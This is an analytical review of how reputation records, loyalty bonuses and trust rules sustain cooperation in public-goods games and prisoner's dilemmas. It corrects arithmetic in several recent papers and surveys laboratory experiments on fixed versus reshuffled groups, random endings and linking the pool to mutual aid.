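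### How much a record must contain

Economists have asked what partners need to know about each other for cooperation to be an equilibrium. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2021), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, distinguish three kinds of record. A first-order record depends only on a player's own past actions. A second-order record also includes what past partners did to that player. An interdependent record takes account of the partners' own records as well. Image scores are first-order and standing is interdependent. (Biologists use "second-order" differently, for rules that consider the receiver's reputation.)

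The game is a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs scaled so that mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A player who defects on a cooperator gets 1 + g, and the cooperator gets −l. For example, if helping lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 8, mutual help gives each player 6. Refusing to help a partner who helps earns 2 more than that, and helping a partner who refuses loses 2. Dividing by 6 to scale the payoffs makes g and l both 1/3.

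| Result | What players know about a partner | When cooperation survives |
|---|---|---|
| Kandori (1992) and others | Only what happened in their own meetings | Only in populations that are small relative to players' patience |
| Takahashi (2010) | All the partner's past actions | Efficient equilibria in the prisoner's dilemma, under looser requirements than those of Clark and colleagues |
| Heller and Mohlin (2018) | A limited sample of the partner's past actions | Completely patient players, even if a few people always defect |
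| Clark and colleagues (2020) | The number of the partner's past defections | g below l/(1 + l), and then only in part |
| Clark and colleagues (2021), first-order records | All the partner's past actions | g below l, with either a small g or a large enough difference between them |
| Clark and colleagues (2021), second-order records | The partner's past actions and what others did to them | Any prisoner's dilemma |

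Michihiro Kandori also studied interdependent labels, which depend on both partners' actions and labels. Unlike the others, Clark and colleagues require strict equilibria in both of their papers, meaning that every player would lose by acting differently. They also allow for errors. In Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium, by contrast, players choose at random between actions with equal payoffs.

Under the strict requirement, first-order records cannot sustain any cooperation when g is at least l. Suppose g equals l. Refusing to cooperate damages Ann's record by the same amount whoever her partner is, and she gains the same amount by it. So if she is willing to cooperate with a good partner, she must be equally willing to cooperate with a bad one. The same is true of everyone, so nobody treats good and bad partners differently, a good record brings no benefit, and everyone defects.

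The argument also applies to the linear public-goods game, because a free-rider in the group of four gains 12 tokens whatever the others do. The square-root pool is worse for cooperation, because a member gains more by holding back when the others contribute a lot. Clark and colleagues (2020) prove that this second type of public-goods game has no strict equilibrium with contributions when records cover only a player's own actions.

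Cooperation is easier to sustain when players give up less by cooperating with a cooperator than with a defector, so that g is smaller than l. Clark and colleagues give the example of animals that mob a predator, which is much less dangerous when others join in. They study a tolerant form of grim trigger in which a record permanently turns bad after K recorded defections. Players cooperate when both records are good and defect otherwise. K has to be high enough that accidents do not leave almost everyone with a bad record, and low enough that players with clean records cannot defect for a while without consequence.

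A third constraint limits how much cooperation is possible. If μ is the share of people with good records, a player whose next recorded defection will turn their record bad gets, on average, μ/(1 − μ) more cooperative rounds, each worth 1, before first meeting a partner with a bad record. The player could then keep their good record by cooperating, but would lose l in that round. The strategy requires them to defect, which they will do only if the record is worth less than l, so μ must be below l/(1 + l). With g = 0.5 and l = 2.5, at most 71 per cent of people can have good records when lives are long and errors rare, so only about half of all meetings can be between two of them.

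More elaborate strategies can remove this limit. In the 2021 paper, players with certain first-order records cooperate even with partners who will defect. Clark and colleagues call these players supercooperators. They prevent too many players from getting permanently bad records, so cooperation can become almost universal under the payoff conditions in the table.

Second-order records solve the problem more simply. Players in good standing cooperate with each other, and both players defect if either is in bad standing. A player loses good standing after any outcome other than mutual cooperation or mutual defection. If Ann meets Ben, who is in bad standing, both defect, and the mutual defection on her record doesn't affect her standing. If she defects on a cooperator, her record shows that and she loses good standing. Nobody needs to trace Ben's history, because his own action reveals his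 standing. One-sided help lacks this advantage because the receiver takes no action that could reveal their standing.

Simple records are also enough to sustain cooperation when players can decline to interact, if declining gives both players less than cooperating does. Nobody then gains by refusing to interact with a cooperator, so observers can treat every refusal as innocent and penalise only defection. A group whose members can avoid free-riders therefore needs less information than one whose members can only free-ride in return. In a public-goods game, this favours letting members choose their partners over having them reduce their contributions.

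### Observers who err or disagree

The discussion so far has assumed that everyone agrees about who is in good standing. Panchanathan and Boyd assume that all members know when someone has failed to help by accident, and they leave out mistaken beliefs because they make the mathematics intractable. Disagreement can do more damage than accidents. Suppose Carol wrongly believes that Ben refused to help someone who deserved it. She refuses to help Ben and considers this justified. Dan, who thinks well of Ben, now thinks badly of Carol and refuses to help her, and those who still think well of Carol turn against Dan.

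Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found eight norms, known as the "leading eight", that sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same opinions. All eight require people to help those in good standing and condemn anyone who refuses to, but they differ in how they judge behaviour towards people in bad standing. In 2018, Christian Hilbe, Laura Schmid and colleagues tested these norms in a model where people see only some interactions, make mistakes and form their own opinions. Strategies that had worked under shared information did not lead to sustained cooperation in this model, and most did not evolve at all, according to IST Austria, the research institute where four of the five researchers worked. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* that only three of the eight still maintained cooperation.

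Wei and colleagues review several remedies from later work. Observers can replace the two labels, good and bad, with graded scores, so that one mistake does not reverse a judgement. They can also judge people on several actions instead of one, which makes it easier to agree. Clark and colleagues (2020) argue that different opinions matter little in their model if partners learn each other's assessments before they act, but they leave open the case in which people keep their assessments to themselves. Each remedy requires more observation or more communication, and both are scarcer in large groups.

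### Reputations of whole groups

In the public-goods version of their model, Clark and colleagues (2020) have each player contribute only if every current partner has a good record. This works if contributors gain enough from one another's contributions. The standard is hard to meet in large groups. If 5 per cent of people have bad records, nine randomly chosen partners all have good records only 63 per cent of the time. Tolerating one partner with a bad record raises this to 93 per cent.

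Wei and colleagues examine how much tolerance is best. In their model, ten people drawn from a population of 60 play a public-goods game, and each regards the other nine as a good group if at least a given fraction of them have good reputations. Each person follows one of the leading eight norms, always contributes or always free-rides, and tends to copy people who earn more. People form their own opinions of one another. They fail to observe one in ten of the games they don't play in, and they misread 5 per cent of the actions they do observe.

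All eight norms sustained some cooperation when members required a moderate fraction of their group to have good reputations before contributing. When the required fraction was too low, members contributed alongside free-riders, who prospered, and when it was too high, they refused so often that observers mistook justified refusals for free-riding. Tolerance also helped with disagreement about reputations, since a single bad reputation no longer triggered a refusal. This partly answers the objection about private opinions, under which only three of the norms had survived in pairs.

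Four of the eight norms did worse than the others because they restore the reputation of a person in bad standing who refuses to contribute to a bad group. Under a strict standard, almost every group looks bad, so permanent free-riders can regain a good reputation by continuing to free-ride. When members required 90 per cent of a group to be good, these norms gave good reputations to more than 70 per cent of the free-riders. The other four norms do not allow this, and at the best standard they kept some cooperation going even with m below 0.5.

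These results are weaker than "sustaining cooperation" suggests. Wei and colleagues identify the best standard by where cooperation first exceeds 10 per cent as the pool's return rises, so a group at this boundary may have closed only a small part of the gap. They also count a pool as a dilemma up to m = 1.18 instead of 1, because people copy those who earn more and a contribution also raises rivals' earnings. Cooperation at m = 0.9 or 0.5 is therefore more relevant here.

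Group reputations can also help free-riders find contributors to exploit. In *Reputation and Punishment sustain cooperation in the Optional Public Goods Game*, Podder, Righi and Pancotto (2021) simulated players who could opt out of the game for a small, certain payoff and who saw the average reputation of their group. Groups played several rounds before they broke up, and members took their reputations with them. Under the best norm, cooperation rose from about 20 to 40 per cent of actions, but the increase came mainly from players who had previously opted out, not from free-riders. The two dominant strategies both joined only groups with a good enough reputation, one to contribute and the other to free-ride. Cooperation became high only when members could also pay to punish each other, and reputation then made most of that punishment unnecessary.

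## Theory: accumulated loyalty scores and bonuses

A reputation deters free-riding only if other people know a player's record and act on it. A bonus tied to a loyalty score does not rely on other players' judgement, so whether it works depends on the size of the bonus and who funds it.

### How large the bonus must be

Suppose that the bonus B × θ comes on top of the earnings from the four-member game, and that rounds before a member joined count as zero in the score. If Ann skips one contribution, she saves 12 tokens at once. Her score is then lower by 1/k in each of the next k rounds, which costs her B/k each time. Each loss counts only if the game lasts that long, so skipping does not pay when

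B × δ(1 − δᵏ) / (k(1 − δ)) ≥ 12.

The table gives the smallest bonus per round that meets this condition.

| Memory window | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 24.0 | 15.0 | 12.6 |
| 3 rounds | 41.1 | 18.4 | 13.3 |
| 10 rounds | 120.1 | 33.6 | 15.7 |

One full contribution brings Ann at most B in total, so no bonus below 12 tokens can work, however likely the game is to continue. The 10-token bonus in the first example of a score would therefore deter nobody. The scheme is in effect a delayed subsidy on contributions, and longer windows need larger bonuses because the payments arrive later, when the game may already have ended. A longer window also spreads out the loss from clerical errors. At δ = 0.95, if the accounts wrongly show that Ann contributed nothing, she loses 12.6 tokens in one round with a one-round window, but about 1.6 tokens in each of ten rounds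 with a ten-round window.

The condition depends on neither Ann's current score nor what the other members do. If the bonus is large enough to meet it, she does best to contribute whether all of the others contribute or none do, unless they respond to her contributions by cutting their own. This is an advantage over trigger strategies, under which universal free-riding is also an equilibrium and members must trust each other to start contributing.

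A bonus can be smaller if members also threaten to stop contributing for good after any shortfall (grim trigger). At δ = 0.4, the threat alone can't sustain cooperation, because grim trigger needs δ to be at least 0.5. A bonus alone must be 30 tokens with a one-round window. With both, a free-rider loses the 12 tokens from cooperation and the bonus in every later round, so a bonus of 6 tokens is enough.

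A known last round weakens the bonus's incentive but doesn't remove it. Suppose everyone knows the game has ten rounds, the window is ten rounds and the bonus is 15.7. A contribution earns about 1.6 tokens in each remaining round, so it needs at least eight more rounds to repay its cost of 12. Selfish members would contribute in rounds one and two and then stop. With a one-round window and a bonus of 12.6, they would contribute through round nine. Paying members at the end what their scores would have earned in later rounds would remove the problem.

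The score measures the share of the endowment contributed, which matters if endowments differ. A member with 30 tokens gives up 18 to earn a full score, while the others give up 12, so at δ = 0.95 and k = 10 that member needs a bonus of 23.6. Counting tokens instead of shares would give everyone the same incentive per token.

In a pool with diminishing returns, a bonus can also be too large. In the square-root pool from the first section, selfish members contribute 1 token each and the efficient contribution is 16. At δ = 0.95 and k = 10, a bonus of 15.7 raises contributions to about 6 tokens, which closes 35 per cent of the gap. A bonus of 19.7 raises them to 16, and at 20.4 or more, members contribute all 20. Contributing 20 instead of 16 lowers earnings only slightly in this pool, from 36 to 35.8 tokens per member, but whoever sets the bonus needs to know the pool's returns as well as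 the members' costs.

### Resetting the score after a lapse

A harsher rule resets the score to zero after any defection. Pant and Yu describe the loyalty score in Coopetition-Gym this way, but their formula is a plain average over the window, so one lapse removes only 1/k of the score.

With a reset, a much smaller bonus seems to be enough to deter skipping. Suppose k = 10, δ = 0.95, and the score rises by a tenth with each contribution after a reset. If Ann has a full score and skips once, her scores in the next ten rounds are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. She loses about 4.5 × B in expected bonuses, so B = 2.7 appears to be enough to outweigh the 12 tokens she saves.

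It does not, because Ann can skip again. If she stops contributing for good, she saves 12 tokens every round and loses only 2.7 in each later round. The one-shot deviation test detects this as long as we apply it after every history, including those in which Ann has just skipped. When her score is zero, contributing once costs her 12 tokens and raises her score by a tenth in each of the next ten rounds. This is the same trade-off as under the plain average, and it requires the same bonus of 15.7.

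The reset creates a trap when the bonus lies between the two figures. With a full score, Ann prefers contributing forever to stopping forever if B is at least 12/δ, or 12.6. With a bonus of 14, established members therefore keep contributing, but newcomers never start and anyone who lapses by accident never returns. A newcomer with a starting score of 0.3 would find it worthwhile to continue, so the group could solve the problem by giving newcomers that score, provided that people can't collect it again by leaving and rejoining. Someone who lapses by accident would need the same help, but a group that gives it after every lapse has in effect abandoned the reset.

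With a plain average, a bonus of 14 would give no member a financial reason to contribute, since no single contribution would repay its cost. The reset therefore saves money only on members who already have high scores and rarely make mistakes.

### Who pays the bonus

An outsider, such as a government or a company that runs a platform, could fund the bonus. With k = 3 and δ = 0.95, four members with full scores together receive 53 tokens per round, while full contribution raises their joint earnings from the game by only 48. The payments are transfers and destroy nothing, but an outsider who recovers none of the money spends more than the members gain from the pool. Funding the bonus this way makes sense only if the pool also benefits people outside the group.

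The members could instead share the cost equally. Each then receives B times their own score and pays a levy of B times the average score. When everyone has contributed fully, the two cancel and each member earns the usual 32 tokens. But the levy weakens the incentive to contribute, because when Ann's contribution raises her bonus, she pays a quarter of the increase through the levy. That leaves three quarters of the bonus as an incentive, so B has to be a third larger, 17.7 for k = 3 and 21.0 for k = 10. With k = 3, a permanent free-rider among three full contributors would earn 44 tokens from the game, pay a levy of 13.3 and keep 30.7, less than the 32 from contributing.

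The bonus scheme only works if members cannot refuse to pay into it. Each token in the bonus fund returns to the group as one token of bonuses, and a payer with the same score as the others gets back a quarter of it. If payment is voluntary, every member would rather leave it to others, which is second-order free-riding again.

A group can avoid collecting money for bonuses by taking them out of the pool's return before sharing it. When all four members contribute fully, the pool returns 128 tokens. With k = 3, the group would set aside 71 for bonuses and divide the remaining 57 equally, so each member would again receive 32 in total. The bonus then divides part of the return according to past contributions, which is possible for the revenue of a shared business but not for street lighting, which everyone on the street enjoys. The scheme also creates debts, because if everybody stopped contributing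 at once, they would still be owed 71 tokens in the next round for their scores and the pool would be empty.

### Loyalty as a fixed taste

In Yu and Pant's January 2026 paper, loyalty is a feeling, so the question of funding does not arise. The n members share an output of ω × (total effort)^β equally, and effort costs c per unit. Unlike a selfish member, one with loyalty θ counts the teammates' total payoff as part of their own, with weight 0.8 × θ (the loyalty benefit). Loyalty also lowers the felt cost of each unit of effort by 30 per cent of θ (cost tolerance).

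To see how much loyalty a team needs, consider one more unit of effort. A selfish member receives 1/n of the extra output and pays the whole cost. The team as a whole receives all of the extra output. Members therefore choose the efficient effort if they weigh benefits against costs n times as heavily as a selfish member does. Loyalty multiplies the weight on benefits relative to costs by

(1 + 0.8θ(n − 1)) / (1 − 0.3θ).

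In a team of four with full loyalty, this is 3.4/0.7, or 4.86. That is more than the 4 required, so fully loyal members work harder than is good for the team. The efficient level of loyalty is 0.83.

When Pant and Yu built the same formula into Coopetition-Gym in May 2026, they had the loyal member count the teammates' average payoff instead of their total. The multiplier becomes (1 + 0.8θ)/(1 − 0.3θ), which is at most 2.57 for any team size, so a team of two can still reach efficiency but larger teams cannot.

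| Team size | Multiplier needed for efficiency | Full loyalty, teammates' total payoff | Full loyalty, teammates' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.57 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.86 | 2.57 |
| 10 | 10 | 11.71 | 2.57 |

Whether members count the total or the average makes a large difference in both of the pools used so far. In the linear game, a member contributes everything once the multiplier reaches 1/m, or 2.5. This requires a loyalty of 0.48 if members count the total and 0.97 if they count the average. In the square-root pool, fully loyal members who count the total would each like to contribute nearly 24 tokens, so they put in all 20 that they have. If they count the average, they contribute 6.6, which closes 37 per cent of the gap between selfish and efficient contributions.

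These figures assume that everyone is equally loyal. Suppose instead that Ann has a loyalty of 0.5 and the other three members of the square-root pool have none. Because Ann also values her teammates' total payoff, she wants the pool to hold about 27 tokens, while the others don't want to add anything once it holds 4. She contributes all 20 of her tokens and they contribute nothing. They earn 37.9 each and she earns 17.9, less than if she had kept her tokens. Yu and Pant report that effort in mixed teams rises step by step with loyalty, but their best-response formula implies that the most loyal members work up to their limit, at most one member makes a partial effort, and the rest do nothing.

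### Loyalty as an earned score

The two papers also differ on where θ comes from. In January, Yu and Pant proposed estimating it from length of service, social ties, the importance of the member's role and stated commitment. None of these is a record of contributions, and the paper treats θ as fixed while members choose their effort, so a selfish member cannot gain loyalty by contributing.

In Coopetition-Gym, loyalty, θ, is the contribution score itself, with a window of 3 to 10 rounds, so a selfish agent would want to earn it if the later rewards were large enough. Pant and Yu claim that agents who always take the same action cannot exploit this kind of loyalty, but an agent that always contributes the maximum earns a perfect score.

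Yu and Pant tried a third possibility in a 50-round simulation, where loyalty rose when the team's output exceeded a target and fell when it did not. Among teams that started at 0.3, average loyalty ended at 0.78 for those that met their targets and 0.14 for those that missed them. A free-rider in a successful team becomes more loyal under this rule without contributing anything, so the rule describes how morale might spread but gives no member a reason to contribute.

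An earned score turns the loyalty term into a bonus like the one derived above, but with a varying size equal to 0.8 times the teammates' average payoff plus 0.3 times the member's own cost. In the linear game, with payoffs measured relative to keeping all tokens, a full score is worth 15.6 tokens when everyone contributes and nothing when nobody does. A lone contributor among free-riders would eventually receive 12.4 tokens per round for a contribution that costs 12, but only after losing about 64 tokens while building up the score over ten rounds. At δ = 0.95 the later gains do not make up for this loss, so universal free-riding remains an equilibrium, a problem that a fixed bonus solves.

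### Checking the printed figures

Each paper contains an arithmetic error that makes free-riding look far worse in the worked examples than it is. In the last step of their proof, Yu and Pant drop a factor of 1/n, so they give the formula for the selfish total, (ωβ/nc)^(1/(1−β)), as the effort of each member. Pant and Yu repeat the formula in May for ω = 25, β = 0.7, c = 1 and n = 4. They print 3.53 units per agent, but the correct result is the earlier figure of 137 in total, or 34 each.

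The January paper makes a similar error in its main example, a software team of six with ω = 30. It gives 3.5 raised to the power 3.33 as 0.62 and concludes that each member works at about 6 per cent of capacity. The correct value is 65, which is again a total for the team. Six members who can each supply at most 10 units can reach only 60, so selfish members of this team would all work at full capacity and there would be no free-riding to overcome.

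The comparisons between loyalty levels are less affected, because the missing factor cancels out of a ratio. Yu and Pant report that members with a loyalty of 0.9 typically work 15 times as hard as members with 0.1. In a team of five with β = 0.5, the middle of the ranges they tested, the multiplier formula also gives a ratio of about 15. But at a loyalty of 0.9 the same team works about 13 per cent more than is efficient, and Yu and Pant count every increase in effort as a success.

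The corrected figures also change what Coopetition-Gym can test. When all four agents contribute 50 units, each earns about 205. An agent that free-rides while the others contribute 50 earns 208.5, a gain of 3.5 units. The loyalty term for an agent with a full score is worth about 179 units per round, roughly 50 times the gain from free-riding. In a single round, any score above 0.11 makes it best to contribute the maximum, and an agent that plays the selfish equilibrium already has a score of 0.68.

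Cooperation in this environment is weak evidence that a modest bonus would work elsewhere. The loyalty term adds 716 units per round to the rewards of four agents who earn 820 from the game itself. The software simply creates these units, but a real group would need a source for them.

### Trust that falls faster than it rises

In the same series of papers, scores and bonuses change what a member earns, while trust changes how members respond to one another. Each member's trust in every other member is a number between 0 and 1. After each round, the rule compares the other member's contribution with the expected amount and converts the difference into a signal between −1 and 1. In the version Pant and Yu use in Coopetition-Gym, a signal of −1 removes 30 per cent of current trust, and a signal of 1 closes 10 per cent of the gap between current trust and 1.

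If Ann's trust in Ben is 0.80 and he defects completely, it falls by 0.24 to 0.56. If he cooperates fully in the next round, it rises by a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, which is 0.44, and reaches 0.604. Later gains are smaller because that distance shrinks, so Ben needs eight rounds of full cooperation to bring trust back above 0.80.

The paper describes this as trust eroding three times faster than it builds, but the ratio depends on the starting point. At a trust of 0.80, one defection removes twelve times as much trust as one cooperative round adds. At 0.25, the loss and the gain are equal. If Ben defects at random in a fraction p of rounds and otherwise cooperates fully, Ann's trust in him averages (1 − p)/(1 + 2p) in the long run. That average is 0.75 if he defects in one round out of ten and 0.25 if he defects in half of all rounds.

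Trust takes longer to recover in the other papers. In October 2025, Yu and Pant added a second quantity, reputation damage, which slows this recovery. It jumps from 0 to 0.6 after one full defection and then fades by 3 per cent per round. In April 2026, they presented a stricter rule, under which trust cannot rise above 1 minus the damage, as if it came from the October paper.

| Version | How trust recovers | Cooperative rounds needed to return to 0.80 |
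|---|---|---|
| Coopetition-Gym, May 2026 | Closes 10 per cent of the distance to 1 | 8 |
| Trust paper, October 2025 | The same, multiplied by 1 minus the damage | 16 |
| Reciprocity paper, April 2026 | Closes 10 per cent of the distance to a ceiling of 1 minus the damage | 48 |

Under the April rule, the ceiling drops to 0.4 after the defection, below Ann's remaining trust of 0.56, so Ben's first eleven cooperative rounds do not raise her trust. In the two papers with reputation damage, a defection also lowers trust more if the victim depends on the defector. If Ann depended on Ben completely, her trust would fall to 0.44 instead of 0.56.

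Contributing exactly the baseline produces a signal of zero, so trust grows only when people contribute more than others expect. The signal also reaches its limit quickly. With the default settings, a shortfall of 2 units produces a signal of −0.96, almost the same as a shortfall of 50. Where agents can contribute up to 50 units, a partner who falls slightly short therefore loses almost as much trust as one who gives nothing.

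Trust scales how members respond to one another. Yu and Pant add to each member's payoff the product of a constant of about 0.2, the member's trust in a partner, the amount by which the partner's contribution exceeds the baseline, and the member's own contribution. In the linear game, each token contributed lowers a member's own payoff by 0.6. If Ann trusts Ben at 0.80 and he contributes 3.75 tokens more than the baseline, the added term gives her 0.2 × 0.80 × 3.75 = 0.6 per token she contributes, which offsets her loss. If his defection lowers her trust to 0.56, he has to exceed the baseline by 5.4 tokens to have the same effect.

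### Reciprocity measured against a member's own past

The April paper replaces the fixed baseline with a moving one. Yu and Pant compare a member's contribution with that member's own average over the last few rounds (five in Coopetition-Gym) and again convert the difference into a response between −1 and 1. A contribution above the average counts as cooperation, and one below it as defection. This baseline has the advantage of adapting when circumstances change, and nobody has to decide what each member owes.

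This is a serious defect for public goods because the rule treats a steady free-rider and a steady contributor the same way, and responds to neither. Someone who has contributed nothing in every round and someone who has contributed 20 tokens in every round both have an average of zero and a signal of zero.

It also rewards lapses. Suppose Ben contributes 20 tokens in every round except each sixth one, when he contributes nothing. When he skips, his signal is −20 and the response is −1. In each of the next five rounds, his recent average is 16, so his usual 20 tokens count as a surplus of 4 and produce a response of almost 1. His responses add up to about 4 over the cycle, while a member who never skips gets 0. Trust also scales the response, and Ben's lapses lower other people's trust in him, which reduces the reward but keeps it positive.

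The worked example in the April paper shows the same problem. A software company keeps its platform's stability at 18 for four quarters, lets it fall to 8 and then restores it to 17. Yu and Pant write that the main developer's response initially stays negative after the recovery. But under their formula, the average of the previous four quarters is 15.5 (they print 16.25), so the signal is positive and the response is about 0.9.

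Yu and Pant acknowledge that a moving average can drift. If everyone contributes a little less each round, the standard falls too. A decline of a tenth of a token per round produces a response of only about −0.3, and once contributions settle at a lower level, that level becomes the standard within five rounds. They recommend fixed baselines where explicit standards exist and moving averages where conditions change. This favors a fixed baseline in a public-goods game with a known efficient contribution.

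The April version also has an incentive problem, because its reciprocity term depends only on what a member's partners did. A partner's generosity makes the member better off but does not raise the member's return from contributing another token in that round. The October term avoids this problem by multiplying the partner's surplus by the member's own contribution.

If trust were measured against a fixed baseline, a steady free-rider would soon lose all trust because he falls short in every round. But the reciprocity term multiplies both rewards and penalties by trust, so once Ann's trust in Ben reaches zero, his next defection no longer affects her response. A group that used these rules would stop rewarding a persistent free-rider, but he would still receive his full share of the pool.

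## Laboratory experiments: repeated groups and visible records

In theory, selfish members should never contribute to a linear pool if they know when the game will end, but almost any level of contributions is possible if chance decides the end. Experimenters test these predictions by paying people, usually students, according to how they play. Almost all the experimental pools are linear, so the fraction of tokens that members contribute is also the share of the gap closed.

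### Contributions start high and fall

Andreoni (1988), in *Why Free Ride?*, formed groups of five, gave each member 50 tokens per round and set m at 0.5. After every round members learned their group's total, but not who had contributed what. In groups that stayed together, members contributed 48 per cent of their tokens in round one and 12 per cent in round ten, the last, when 70 per cent of them contributed nothing. In earlier experiments, too, contributions were about halfway to the efficient level when people played once and declined when they played repeatedly.

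Visible records do not stop contributions from declining on their own. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005), in *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, ran a 15-round baseline game with groups of 16 and an m of 0.2. After each round, the screen showed each member's contributions in that round and the previous two, and their average so far. Each member was identified by the same letter throughout the game, so the others could follow individuals. Members contributed 67 per cent of their tokens in round one, 31 per cent in round three and 8 per cent in round fifteen. They knew who was free-riding, but could only respond by contributing less, which hurt everyone.

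### Fixed and reshuffled groups

Selfish people might contribute early in the game to encourage others to contribute, then stop near the end. This would make sense only in a fixed group, so Andreoni compared fixed groups with groups of five that a computer reshuffled from a pool of 20 after every round. He expected the fixed groups to contribute more, especially at the start, if their members were behaving strategically.

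| Percentage of tokens contributed | Fixed groups | Reshuffled groups |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 48 | 51 |
| Round 5 | 37 | 46 |
| Round 10 | 12 | 24 |
| Average of all ten rounds | 33 | 41 |

The fixed groups contributed less than the reshuffled groups in every round. Rachel Croson repeated the experiment with groups of four, and this time the fixed groups contributed more (*Partners and strangers revisited*, 1996). Andreoni and Croson later counted 13 such comparisons in *Partners versus Strangers* (2008). Fixed groups contributed more in five, reshuffled groups contributed more in four, and the other four showed no difference.

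Reshuffling also does not fully prevent repeated contact. With 20 people in groups of five, a player has about a two-in-three chance of meeting at least one member of the previous group again in the next round, and the chance is almost the same in Croson's pools of 12. Players could not recognise each other, but a free-rider's effect on others could still affect the free-rider in later rounds. In a separate experiment on reshuffling, cooperation was about 15 percentage points higher when people met others from a set of only four than when they were less likely to meet again.

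Andreoni and Croson both found that unexpectedly restarting the game had a much stronger effect in fixed groups than in reshuffled ones. After round ten, Andreoni told some participants that they would play another ten rounds, although he stopped after three. The average contribution in fixed groups returned to within 0.2 tokens of its round-one level. Reshuffled players raised their contributions from 9.9 to 14.5 tokens, but two rounds later they were down to 5.3. Only three fixed groups took part in this restart, but Croson's replication was larger. If contributions had fallen only because people learned that free-riding pays, the restart should not have raised them.

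### Matching what others contribute

Many people contribute if they expect others to, a behaviour called conditional cooperation. In *Theories of Commitment, Altruism and Reciprocity*, Croson tested several motives against each other in linear public-goods games and found strong support for reciprocity. People in her experiments who expected more from the rest of their group contributed more.

Matching can make contributions decline even if most members are willing to cooperate. Suppose three members of a group of four each contribute whatever the other three averaged in the previous round, and the fourth never contributes. If the three start at 12 tokens, each sees an average of 8 and contributes 8 in the next round. Their contributions fall by a third every round, to about 0.3 tokens in round ten.

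Contributions can decline even in a group with no free-riders. In 2010, Urs Fischbacher and Simon Gächter asked people how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others, then had them play the repeated game. On average, people only partly matched the others' contributions, which is enough to explain the decline. If all four members contribute 80 per cent of the others' average from the previous round, a contribution of 12 tokens in round one falls to 1.6 in round ten.

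This also helps explain the restart. Selfish members have a reason to contribute while conditional cooperators can still respond. That reason weakens as the end approaches and returns when ten more rounds are added.

### Games with a random end

Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, compared known and random endings with 180 students in fixed groups of four. Each member had five tokens per round, worth a dollar each if kept, and m was 0.5. Fifteen groups played 6 rounds and fifteen played 11. For the other fifteen, the experimenters rolled a die after each round and continued unless it showed a six, so δ was 5/6 and a game lasted 6 rounds on average.

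| Percentage of tokens contributed | Known end, 6 rounds | Known end, 11 rounds | Random end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three rounds | 53 | 50 | 56 |
| Last three rounds | 38 | 20 | 55 |
| Whole game | 45 | 38 | 54 |

Contributions in the first three rounds were similar in all three versions, and the differences could easily be chance. They then fell as a known end approached, to 10 per cent in the last round of the 11-round games, but did not fall steadily when the end was random. Only five groups in the random version played a sixth round and only three played an eleventh, so there is little data on its late rounds. Anderson and colleagues found that these groups had not been unusually cooperative from the start.

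These results modestly support the theory. With m = 0.5 and four members, grim trigger can sustain full contributions whenever δ is at least 1/3, and the actual δ was far higher, at 5/6. Grim trigger would have been worth trying even for a member who thought each of the others had only a 46 per cent chance of playing it and would otherwise never contribute. Yet the groups closed only about half of the gap. The random end seems to have prevented a collapse in contributions without raising them at the start, even though a forward-looking selfish member would already have had a reason to contribute then.

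Earlier experiments found a smaller overall effect. In *An experimental study of finitely and infinitely repeated linear public goods games* (Lugovskyy, Puzzello and colleagues, 2017), participants played 15 games each, in groups of two or four. Some games lasted exactly five rounds, and others continued after each round with probability 0.8. Overall cooperation did not differ consistently between the two types of game across all treatments, although Anderson and colleagues note that contributions were higher with a random end in the treatment closest to their own. As participants gained experience, contributions in the last round of the fixed-length games dropped further below those in the games with a random end.

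At δ = 0.8, full contributions can be an equilibrium only if m is at least 0.29 in a group of four and 0.56 in a group of two. Lugovskyy and colleagues found that cooperation rose with m, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence for strategic behaviour, because a higher m also makes contributing cheaper for people who simply want to help the group.

Jane Sell and Rick Wilson ran a better test in 1999 by changing only the probability of another round, δ. In their game, which had a non-linear pool and yes-or-no contributions, a higher δ did not by itself raise cooperation. The evidence that it does is stronger for pairs. Perc and colleagues plot first-round cooperation in many repeated prisoner's dilemmas against the δ at which tit-for-tat earns as much as permanent defection in a population divided equally between the two. This threshold is stricter than the one for equilibrium, and the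 further δ rises above it, the more often people cooperate in the first round. Cooperation is harder in groups because one sceptical member can set off a decline.

### Linking the pool to mutual aid

In 2002, Manfred Milinski, Dirk Semmann and Hans-Jürgen Krambeck published an experiment that gave people a way to respond to individual free-riders. They recruited 114 first-year students in Hamburg and formed 19 groups of six, each of which played two games. Each student began with 20 German marks, kept one pseudonym for the whole session, and was paid anonymously.

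In a public-goods round, each member decided whether to put 2.50 marks into a pool. The experimenters doubled the pool and divided it equally among the six members, so m was 1/3. A screen then showed everyone's decision beside their pseudonym for 20 seconds. In a mutual-aid round, each member could give 2.50 marks to another member, who would receive 4. Before a member decided, the screen showed how the potential receiver had behaved in both games. Nobody could repay a gift directly, because members never received from anyone they might give to.

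Ten groups alternated between a public-goods game and a mutual-aid game for 16 rounds. The other nine played eight public-goods rounds in a row and then eight rounds of mutual aid. Contributions in these nine groups fell during the first eight rounds, as they usually do. Contributions in the alternating groups did not fall significantly and were much higher on average. The alternating groups also earned more from the public-goods rounds.

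Students who had just refused to contribute were more likely to be refused help in the following round. Contributing cost a student 1.67 marks after subtracting their share of the return, while missing out on help cost 4 marks. If donors looked only at the last public-goods round, contributing paid when it raised the chance of receiving help by at least 42 percentage points. A smaller increase would have been enough if donors also remembered older refusals.

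Students in the nine other groups knew from the start that they would play both games. When mutual aid began, others tended to refuse them more often if they had refused more often in the public-goods rounds. This did not keep the groups' contributions up, so a consequence several rounds away seems to have been too remote or too hard to foresee to influence the students.

As a direct test of the link, all 19 groups finished with four public-goods rounds, and every second group learned beforehand that no more mutual aid would follow. Contributions fell in the informed groups but held up in the others, whether the groups had previously alternated between the games or played them in blocks. Members of every group could see each other's contributions, so the difference came from the prospect of needing help. Each condition had only four or five groups, but the differences were large and statistically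 clear.

According to the paper's abstract, contributions drop quickly to zero without this prospect. That seems too strong, since the scale on the chart of cooperation by round starts at 35 per cent.

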